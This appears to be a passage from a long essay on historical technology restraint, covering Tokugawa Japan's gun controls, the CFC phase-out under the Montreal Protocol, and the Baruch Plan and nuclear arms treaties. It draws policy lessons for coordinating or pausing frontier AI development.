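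Historians have become more cautious about the battle of Nagashino. *Bakumatsu [Late Tokugawa] Period*, Hoya's lecture notes from the University of Tokyo, mentions doubts that the winning side's gunners fired in three rotating ranks. The winners also probably had fewer guns than in the legend. But by the 1590s gunners made up about 30% of Japanese forces, so guns had clearly proved effective.

Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country in 1600, and his family ruled it until 1868 through a military government called the shogunate. Regional lords kept their own lands and soldiers, and many had fought against him. In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and powder to move to the town of Nagahama and to have every order approved in the capital, Edo (now Tokyo). According to lupusyonderboy's newsletter *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the official in charge approved almost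 no orders except the shogun's, and the shogun paid the gunsmiths to do nothing.

### Perrin's version

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the story famous. His book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword, spear and bow. The government never formally banned guns, and Kirkus Reviews (1979) describes it as getting rid of them slowly and patiently. According to a review in the magazine Rain, Ieyasu brought gun production and purchasing under his control, then gradually ordered fewer guns while still paying the gunsmiths.

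By 1673, according to lupusyonderboy, the standing order was for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. At that rate, equipping 10,000 gunners would have taken about 52 years. The order later fell to 35 large matchlocks and 250 small ones.

Perrin thought the main pressure came from the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. A quickly trained peasant with a gun could kill a samurai who had spent years mastering the sword. An essay on the Nippon Foundation's website lists three more of Perrin's reasons: a wish to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, a belief among foreigners that Japan was too strong to invade, and contempt for a Western culture of guns, Christianity and commerce. The essay is sympathetic to Perrin, but its author doubts that any nation would decide a matter of its own survival on ethical or aesthetic grounds.

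Perrin, who had served in the Korean War, offered Japan's retreat from firearms as a model for people trying to control nuclear weapons. He also took it as proof that people can control technology in general. Watt, a historian, was not persuaded, because the retreat had happened during a long peace in a closed feudal country.

### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians raise a more basic objection, that the Japanese never gave up their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their work. Farmers used guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer, and they often owned more guns than the warriors did. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had over 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. On Shiiba mountain, villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836.

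The aftermath of the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few serious revolts of the period, is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. The lord of the Karatsu domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his area, then lost his position for failing to prevent the revolt. The new lord, whom the shogunate had appointed, gave the guns back as soon as he took office in 1639, which a government trying to abolish guns would be unlikely to allow.

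Warriors did not treat guns as beneath them. Schools of gunnery produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621, and in 1620 the shogunate added a gun salute to its New Year ceremonies. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how guns took on new roles, from tools to regalia, depending on who owned them.

People nearly stopped shooting at each other. An ordinance of 1610 forbade villagers to use guns, bows or spears in disputes over land or water, on pain of death for everyone in a village that disobeyed. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and peasants that neither would fire on the other. Villagers who brought guns to a protest fired them as signals. By the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally prohibited lords from shooting at protesters unless the protesters also used guns. As in the trust game, each side held back as long as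 it expected the other to, but in Japan a stronger party was ready to punish whoever broke the peace.

### Why gunmaking declined

Several historians think peace alone explains the fall in gun production. lupusyonderboy quotes Conrad Totman, who wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended," and Peter Lorge, who similarly held that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. The newsletter also quotes Alexander Astroth, who disagrees. He argues that the shogunate ended gunmaking on purpose, to stop the lords from getting guns at home or from abroad, and that once the lords were cut off, the shogunate had no need to make guns itself.

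The timing suggests that both sides are partly right. Gunsmiths in Sakai, near Osaka, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s, when the country had been at peace for a generation. Farmers and hunters probably accounted for much of that demand. By about 1700, the gunsmiths were making 500 a year or fewer. The sharpest drops came after the shogunate restricted village guns around Edo in 1657 and extended similar rules to the whole country in the 1680s. Peace therefore explains why guns left the battlefield, but regulation substantially reduced the licensed trade.

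Figures for the licensed trade also exaggerate the decline. Local smiths took over many of the old centres' customers, and people made and sold guns in secret. Inspectors in the Kishū domain counted about 7,000 guns for hunting and crop protection and confiscated another 8,000. Some lords also broke the rules. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking in Kunitomo, one of the main centres, and then set up a secret gun works in his own domain.

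It is also not clear that the Japanese rejected better guns on principle. They had known of flintlocks, which need no burning cord, since 1643, and Perrin says they never adopted them because the shogun was not interested. They also had a practical reason. Romanchev (2024), in *Guns for the Samurai*, reports that in the 1840s samurai still considered flintlocks less accurate, because the blow of the flint disturbed their aim, and that the guns often misfired. European armies could tolerate these faults because they relied on massed fire, but Hoya notes that Japanese gunnery emphasised individual marksmanship.

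On the main question, the evidence favours Perrin's critics. The Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped fighting with them, and the shogunate's main concern was who had them. Perrin still has a point about progress, because Japanese guns barely changed between the 1540s and the 1840s. That would be very strange if technology advanced regardless of what society wanted.

### Why the controls lasted

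The shogunate had authority over nearly all the licensed gunmakers, and it could usually make the lords obey. Lords had to spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Travelling with a large retinue and keeping a residence in Edo left them less money for weapons. The shogunate was much stronger than any single lord, so it never had to negotiate limits with an equal, as the nuclear powers later did. Its control had gaps, such as the secret works at Sendai, but for two centuries none was large enough to threaten it.

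Japan also had no foreign enemy able to exploit its retreat from firearms. Its invasions of Korea had failed in the 1590s, and in the 1630s the shogunate cut off most contact with the outside world. A European government might have been just as glad to disarm its nobles, but a neighboring king would have noticed and could have attacked.

Finally, the people who imposed the restrictions gained from them. Fewer guns in the hands of former enemies made a coup less likely. The lords liked controlling the guns in their villages, and the samurai kept their standing as the country's official fighters. Much of the burden fell on farmers, who needed permission to replace or even repair a gun but had little say in the rules.

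### Perry's ships and the return of the gun

Japan's safety from foreigners was already in doubt before the Americans came. While Britain was defeating China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, Takashima Shūhan, an official in Nagasaki, bought muskets and cannon from Dutch traders and equipped about 300 men. In 1841 he demonstrated the weapons to the shogunate's officials, who were impressed and bought them. The government arrested him the following year. Romanchev says he was charged with overstepping his authority, while MLIT's *Takashima-Style Cannon* attributes the arrest to his support for Western technology.

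In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open to trade, as the National Library of Australia's *The final act and the restoration* recounts. The shogunate pardoned Takashima and made him a military instructor. In 1855 it planned to make 10,000 guns, and according to Hoya its contractors had made 8,000 by 1861. An American merchant ship also delivered 10,000 flintlocks in 1855, at $5 each.

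Many of the early imports were already obsolete. Hoya quotes an account of an 1865 contest between Japanese and Western guns. A master of the matchlock and his best pupils fired repeatedly at a metal target 200 yards away and mostly missed. An 11-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle then put every bullet halfway through the metal.

By then imports were growing very quickly. The port figures Romanchev collects add up to about 607,000 small arms between 1863 and 1869, including an estimate for Yokohama in 1866, where a fire destroyed the records. A lower count puts the total at about 517,000, which is still more than two and a half times the roughly 200,000 matchlocks Japan had before Perry. Japan imported about 168,000 small arms in 1867 alone.

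Few of these guns were used against foreigners. *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) describes how the shogunate and the domains prepared to fight each other, until their demand for foreign arms overshadowed all other international trade. An 1858 treaty had left arms imports under the shogunate's control, but a senior official allowed purchases in the open ports the next year, and in 1863 the shogunate was trying to regain control. Satsuma, one of the domains that overthrew the shogunate, bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki over about two years in the late 1860s.

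Perry's arrival exposed Japan to foreign navies and, within about ten years, ended the shogunate's control over the supply of guns, because its rivals could buy from foreign merchants. Holding back from new weapons would now have left the shogunate outgunned at home as well as abroad. Between 1862 and 1867 it replaced its mixed units of gunners, archers and spearmen with rifle troops, but it fell in 1868 in what *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition* (Howell, 2024) calls the archipelago's first large-scale conflict in two centuries.

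If a government today controlled every AI developer within its borders but faced a capable rival abroad, it would be in the shogunate's position after 1853, when control at home was no longer enough.

### Greedy choice or restraint?

The rulers' choices look greedy throughout. Limiting other people's guns made the shogunate safer immediately and required little sacrifice, and it kept its own guns. Later shoguns were free to reverse the policy, but they inherited the same incentive and had little reason to do so until the nineteenth century. The policy could therefore last for more than two centuries without any shogun binding his successors. This makes Japan weaker evidence against the third premise of the greedy argument, that those who choose today cannot bind those who choose later.

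The first premise, that each step benefits whoever takes it, did not hold for the shogunate either. After the civil wars, a better gun would have brought it little advantage and might have ended up in a rival's hands. The US regulators who banned strep A vaccine trials would not have shared in the gains from a vaccine, but the shogunate had an even stronger motive for restriction because it gained from the restriction itself.

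Short-termism may even have helped to prolong the restrictions. Their most harmful effect was military weakness against foreigners, which Japan did not suffer from until some two hundred years after the policy began. A ruler who cared a lot about the distant future would have had more reason to keep improving Japan's guns, or at least to study what the Dutch were selling.

The arrest of Takashima comes closest to a refusal under pressure, since by 1842 officials had seen Western weapons at work and Britain was winning its war in China. But the officials were still protecting their control at home at a time when the foreign threat had not yet reached Japan, and they hired Takashima once it had.

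## The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

Japan's shogunate could restrict guns because it had no equal at home and no enemy nearby. Nobody had that kind of power over chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, the chemicals that once cooled most of the world's fridges. Competing firms in many countries made them at a profit. Yet rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and the rest of the world by 2010.

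Manufacturers liked CFCs because they were cheap, stable and neither toxic nor flammable. By the early 1970s they also used them in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam.

### A theory and a cheap ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gases went. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the ground from ultraviolet light, in two steps:

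Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for fifty years or more. Few products seem to fit the greedy argument better, since a firm that sold a tonne of CFCs earned its money at once, while the harm, mostly skin cancer, would come decades later and fall on the whole world.

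The industry fought the theory. DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, called it unproven but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Once the news spread, Americans bought far fewer aerosol sprays, even before the government acted. The drop in sales made CFC sprays less profitable and softened the industry's opposition. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans.

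The ban came seven years before anyone reported an ozone hole, so visible harm cannot explain it. It was cheap because other propellants cost less than CFCs and many people were happy to use roll-on deodorant instead. CFCs were harder to replace in fridges, foam and industrial cleaning, and their use there kept growing. World production of the two main CFCs fell for some years after 1974 but had nearly returned to its peak by the mid-1980s. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further rules seemed unlikely.

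### DuPont changes its position

In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused this loss, so governments were still acting largely on a prediction.

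DuPont came to support international limits on CFCs in 1986 but resisted a complete halt. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three US senators that the evidence did not justify one. Within three weeks, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Financial incentives mattered as well as the evidence. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. A lawsuit was pushing the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) towards new domestic rules. Those rules alone would have driven customers to foreign competitors, so American producers were better off with a global limit. The substitutes also cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would buy them until the law made CFCs scarce. DuPont had large research laboratories and could expect to do well in the market for substitutes.

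DuPont opposed a full phase-out until 1988, which doesn't quite fit the cynical view that it backed the treaty for profit. But the prospect of selling the replacements helps to explain why it gave in so quickly.

### Why the United States would have acted alone

The law professor Cass Sunstein compared the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and traced much of the difference to American self-interest. As Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if nobody else did. The EPA's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars, show by how much:

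| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cuts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| Other countries cut too | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit was skin-cancer deaths avoided, many of them among people not yet born. Acting alone brought an estimated 65 times what it cost, so it could still have been worthwhile even if the EPA had badly misjudged the value of a life or future CFC use. The decision also didn't require a far-sighted government. If the average benefit arrived 75 years after the cost, discounting it by a further 5% a year would shrink the total benefit from 1,363 to about 35, still more than the cost of 21.

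In the terms of the race models, the United States was in Safe Harmony, where holding back is the best choice whatever the others do. Other governments judged their interests differently. Orszag and Dinan (2008) point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain, which later favoured limits on greenhouse gases, was much more reluctant to limit ozone-destroying chemicals.

### How the treaty changed each country's best choice

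A small country's own CFCs hardly affect the ozone above it, so it has an incentive to let others make the cuts. It may even profit from those cuts by building factories to supply customers whose old suppliers have closed. The economist Scott Barrett therefore argues that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, and *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) discusses trade restrictions as one way to do this.

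#### Trade limits

The Montreal Protocol required its members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later extended the limits to exports and to goods such as fridges that contained the chemicals.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 6 and that its own cuts bring it a benefit of 1. Without a treaty, it keeps using them. Now suppose that its trade in CFCs and related goods is worth 10, and that a share p of this trade is with members. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members, or 10p. If it joins, it loses its trade with outsiders, or 10(1 − p). Joining pays when

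1 − 6 − 10(1 − p) ≥ −10p,

which simplifies to p ≥ 0.75. The result is a trust game with many players. If hardly anyone has joined, nobody wants to, and once three-quarters of the trade is inside, everyone does.

The danger in such a game is that every country waits for the others to join. To prevent this, the Montreal Protocol would take effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. An early signatory therefore did not risk cutting itself off from most of its trading partners.

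Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade was credible because carrying it out helped the members, whose own cuts would have achieved less if imports had offset them. Such restrictions do not always persuade a country to join a treaty. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, in which Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, identifies similar provisions.

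#### Payments

Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and were about to buy millions of fridges. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to pay for these countries to switch away from the chemicals, through what became the Multilateral Fund. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined.

India had been planning to expand its CFC industry. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India signed the Montreal Protocol in 1992 because its export market was shrinking and the protocol's fund had promised it money. China had joined the year before.

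In the example, with a payment of 3, the share at which joining is worthwhile falls from 75% to 60%, below the two-thirds in the entry rule. If substitutes then halve the cost of giving up CFCs, the share falls to 45%.

| What the treaty and the market offer | Joining pays once members account for |
|---|---|
| No trade limits or payments | never |
| Trade limits | 75% of the country's trade |
| Trade limits and a payment of 3 | 60% |
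| The same, with substitutes at half the cost | 45% |

Payments only work if the recipients trust the donors to pay. In a law-journal note from the treaty's second decade, Duval treated it as an open question whether a donor that failed to pay was breaking the treaty. But the fund has survived. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, though nearly half of that was carried over from earlier years.

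#### Deadlines and substitutes

The 1987 text required only a freeze at 1986 levels, then a 20% cut, then a 50% cut. The London meeting replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 the members brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

Starting small gave firms time to develop replacements. Firms could also see that a market for those replacements was coming, so DuPont and its competitors invested, prices fell, and the next deadline met less resistance. The first substitutes, HCFCs, still did some damage to ozone. The HFCs that followed do not damage ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut them too.

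The incentives to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals were nearly ideal for greedy actors, because each step towards stopping was reasonable to take for its own sake.

### The CFC-11 cheating case

Some firms cheated. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, once common in foam, in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. The most likely explanation was new emissions of roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

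In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and wind models to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators had already found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

China's government tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes a year, near their level before the rise. Much of the remainder leaked from old foam and equipment.

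Scientists abroad could detect this without China's permission or factory inspections, because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere. But the cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it. In Fudenberg and Koh's running example, pacing between two AI firms facing a hazard of 8% a year breaks down if cheating takes longer than about three years to detect.

Monitoring under the treaty is still incomplete. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at the November 2026 meeting, members discussed a continuing gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, another potent greenhouse gas. They encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

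### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The 2022 UN assessment projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a slightly later date for the Antarctic, with the hole recovering in the 2070s. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

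The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole was shallower than other large holes on record, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026). If chlorine and bromine had still been at their levels in the year 2000, it would have been one to two million square miles larger.

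An exemption in the treaty may do more lasting damage than the illegal foam did. The limits do not cover chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges both assumptions. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% now escapes. At current rates this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in 2066, much later than the UN's date of 2040, so the study is presumably tracking the chlorine left in the atmosphere and not the ozone itself.

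### Does the case refute the greedy argument?

The phase-out of CFCs refutes the crude claim that a profitable technology is unstoppable. Firms were making money from CFCs and most of the harm lay in the future, yet production stopped. But in a hard test, the people who stopped would also have had no cheap substitute. The United States banned CFCs on the strength of a theory in uses where they were easy to replace, but little happened in other uses until replacements were in sight, so people did not have to give up their fridges.

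The decision has lasted for nearly forty years, but the treaty hardly binds anyone. A member can leave on a year's notice once it has been subject to the limits for four years. The decision's survival therefore does little to undermine the premise that today's decision-makers cannot bind later ones. No country has left, probably because it would gain little. The old factories are gone, the substitutes work, and a country that went back to CFCs would lose trade. As in Japan, successors had little reason to reverse the policy, though here negotiators had deliberately created much of that situation.

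### What carries over to AI

CFCs and frontier AI models both have few producers. Five firms made all the CFCs in the United States, and only a few companies train frontier models, using chips from even fewer suppliers. Countries that control those chips could refuse to sell them to anyone outside an agreement, if they could track where the chips went. This would put more pressure on countries outside the agreement than the ban on CFC imports did, because advanced chips are much harder to learn to make than CFCs. But it would also cost the sellers more, which makes the threat less believable.

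Finding substitutes is the larger difficulty. Many users would be content with today's models or with narrow systems built for one task, just as most people were content with a different propellant. But a company or government that wants the most capable system in the world cannot accept a less capable one. Incumbents might still tolerate a freeze, since they could keep selling their existing models without paying to train the next one. The EPA's production quotas similarly benefited CFC makers, who could charge more as supplies shrank. A developer that was behind would have much less reason to agree to a freeze.

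No agency can produce a table like the EPA's for superintelligence. By the time governments signed the ozone treaty, they had measurements of thinning ozone and estimates of how many cancers each further loss would cause. AI researchers disagree about whether the risk from superintelligence is nearer 1% or 50%. Acting alone also achieves less in a race. The United States expected to get back $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs, even if it acted alone. In the worked example, a developer that refuses step six while its rival goes ahead avoids an expected loss of 4 but gives up a gain of 10.

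Ozone loss also depends on the total amount of gas released, so a treaty that stops 99% of production prevents nearly all the harm. Thirteen thousand tonnes a year of illegal CFC-11 did limited damage before anyone detected it. But a single developer that secretly built an uncontrollable superintelligence could cause all the harm that an AI moratorium was meant to prevent.

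## Nuclear and biological weapons

Giving up atomic weapons carried a military risk that giving up CFCs did not, because a handful of hidden bombs could decide a war. When the United States offered in 1946 to hand the technology to an international body, both it and the Soviet Union had to consider what would happen to them if the other cheated.

### The American offer

In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but its leaders knew the monopoly would end because other countries' scientists could work out the physics. That month Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, led the committee's technical advisers. The Department of State published their work in March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal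 report.

The advisers' main difficulty was that making fuel for a power station involves most of the same steps as making a bomb, so a country could get close to a weapon without breaking a ban. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes their conclusion that no ban could provide security if it relied only on inspection and similar police methods. They proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous activities, such as separating bomb-grade uranium, and leave the safe ones to national governments. Inspectors would then not have to guess what a national separation plant was for, because having one would break the rules.

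The authority would also do research. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the advisers thought an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. They estimated that if a government seized one of the authority's plants, it would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious danger, which would give other countries time to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing between AI firms depends on the same kind of early warning.

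President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the offer to the United Nations. On 14 June, Baruch told the delegates that they faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He kept the international authority, but he thought it might give as little as three months' warning, and that warning alone was not enough. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how he added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. In return, the United States would eventually stop making bombs, destroy those it had and share what it knew.

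### Who would go first?

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then set up a system of control. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people, so the bomb had become the main counterweight to the much larger Soviet army. But the Americans never specified when they would give up the bomb, or exactly what conditions would have to be met first.

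Their plan also began with a survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, saw why Moscow might object. He observed that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their uranium supplies and of their scientific progress (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The plan required them to show both cards at the start, after which the United States could decide whether to proceed.

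Each government proposed the order in which the other side took the risk, and we can use invented numbers to illustrate how much trust each order required. Suppose the Soviet Union would lose 3 points by opening its territory and gain 10 from American disarmament at the end. Under the American order, joining makes sense only if the Soviets think the United States is at least 30% likely to finish the process. Now suppose the United States would lose 10 points by giving up its bombs and gain 12 from reliable control of everyone else. Under the Soviet order, the Americans would need to be at least 83% sure that control would follow.

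Inspections caused a similar problem. In July 1946 Gromyko called them incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviets later accepted periodic visits to declared plants, but not inspectors who lived in the country, and according to Wu their proposals largely left out hidden plants. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any system could have satisfied both governments, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed Soviet facilities that it might then attack.

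The veto dispute was less important than Baruch believed. Acheson and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had told the American public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he had little room to compromise. In 1947 the Soviets suggested that the authority might make some decisions by majority vote, and Wu thinks the Americans may have missed a chance to bargain.

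At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued without agreement until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. American estimates after the war of how long that would take had ranged from 5 to 25 years.

### Competing explanations of the failure

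One explanation is that Stalin would never have accepted a plan that denied him a bomb. He had started a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved a Soviet proposal for UN inspection bodies in late 1946. His approval may have been tactical, since a Soviet scientific adviser had recently complained that appearing to oppose all verification weakened the Soviet position. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

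If Gromyko was right, each country wanted a bomb whatever the other did, so the two were in a prisoner's dilemma and rearranging the stages would not have helped much.

Others put more of the blame on Washington. Many officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage and expected the monopoly to last for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. Groves had also supported publishing a primer on the bomb in August 1945. The Soviet secret police translated it and printed 30,000 copies. The United States tested bombs at Bikini Atoll less than a month after the UN talks began, which probably made its offer to disarm less believable.

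Clumsy diplomacy and the quarrel over Eastern Europe are further explanations. Henry Stimson, who left the government in September 1945, had wanted to bring the Soviets into atomic development quickly. Instead, Truman reached an agreement with Britain and Canada before approaching Moscow.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. They doubt that better policymaking alone would have saved the plan, but suggest it might have succeeded if the two countries had been equally strong, if Stalin had died in 1945, or if leaders had been far more concerned about the long term. Most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead.

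This is the short-termism that the greedy argument describes, but more foresight might not have been enough to produce an agreement. If American leaders had thought harder about the 1960s, they might have traded away their nuclear monopoly while it still gave them leverage. But a far-sighted Stalin would have seen that he could have his own bomb in a few years if he refused the deal.

Force was another way to stop the Soviet programme. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten one. But the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947, didn't know where many of the Soviet plants were, and expected the Red Army to overrun much of Europe in response, a stronger retaliation than any lord could have mounted against the shogunate.

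### Testing, spread and numbers

After 1949 it was too late to stop the atomic bomb from being built or to keep it to one country. Governments instead negotiated agreements to limit where countries tested bombs, how many countries had them and how many bombs each could keep. Recent draft treaties on AI borrow from these agreements.

| What governments limited | Main agreements | Result |
|---|---|---|
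| Testing | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Tests moved underground and later became rare, although the 1996 treaty has never taken effect |
| Spread | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
| Numbers | INF Treaty (1987), START I (1991), New START (2010) | The world total fell from over 70,000 warheads to about 12,200 |

#### The test bans

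In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. Nothing bound them to continue, but the pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. Within two months of resuming, the Soviet Union had exploded the largest bomb in history. So rivals can pause without an enforceable agreement, but a government can use the pause to prepare for more tests.

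The Cuban missile crisis came a year later. The Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US Navy blockaded the island. On the worst day, a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane. A crew member of a Soviet submarine later said that his captain had considered firing a nuclear torpedo that day at the ships harassing them. Kennedy afterward put the odds of war between one in three and even.

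Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space. The crisis probably helped, because both leaders had just lived through a danger that had once seemed distant. But negotiations had begun four years before the crisis, and parents were already worried about radioactive fallout, which researchers had found in children's teeth.

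The 1963 nuclear test ban covered tests above ground because countries could detect those from abroad. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted about seven a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. Both countries also gave up little by agreeing to the ban, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than it had before.

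The Cuban missile crisis also made nuclear weapons more appealing. A Soviet diplomat reportedly warned an American official that his country would never let itself be pushed around like that again. The world's stock of warheads more than doubled between 1962 and the mid-1980s. A near-disaster can therefore make leaders more careful with a technology and also persuade the weaker side that it needs more of it.

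Governments may not get an equivalent warning about AI in time. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the world saw what atomic bombs did to two cities before trying to control them, whereas future technologies may not cause such obvious harm until after governments need to act.

#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that already had them promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that members don't divert material to bombs. The LessWrong forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026) describes the agency as much weaker than the authority Baruch wanted.

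For most countries, deciding whether to build nuclear weapons is a trust game. A government that would build a bomb if its neighbour did may be happy to avoid the expense if inspectors can confirm that its neighbour is holding back. Some countries also decided that they were better off without weapons they already had. South Africa, for example, built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first concentrated on plants that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared plants until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The majority in the UN talks of the 1940s had wanted access to undeclared sites to detect such programmes. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gave its inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003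 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker evidence that countries would stop developing a powerful technology than its success suggests. The strongest rivals kept their nuclear weapons, and many of the countries that promised not to acquire any were protected by an ally's.

#### The large cuts

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the first numerical limits on their nuclear arsenals, which covered missile launchers. Both sides responded by putting several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. The total peaked in the mid-1980s at more than 70,000 warheads, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, and has since fallen by about 83%.

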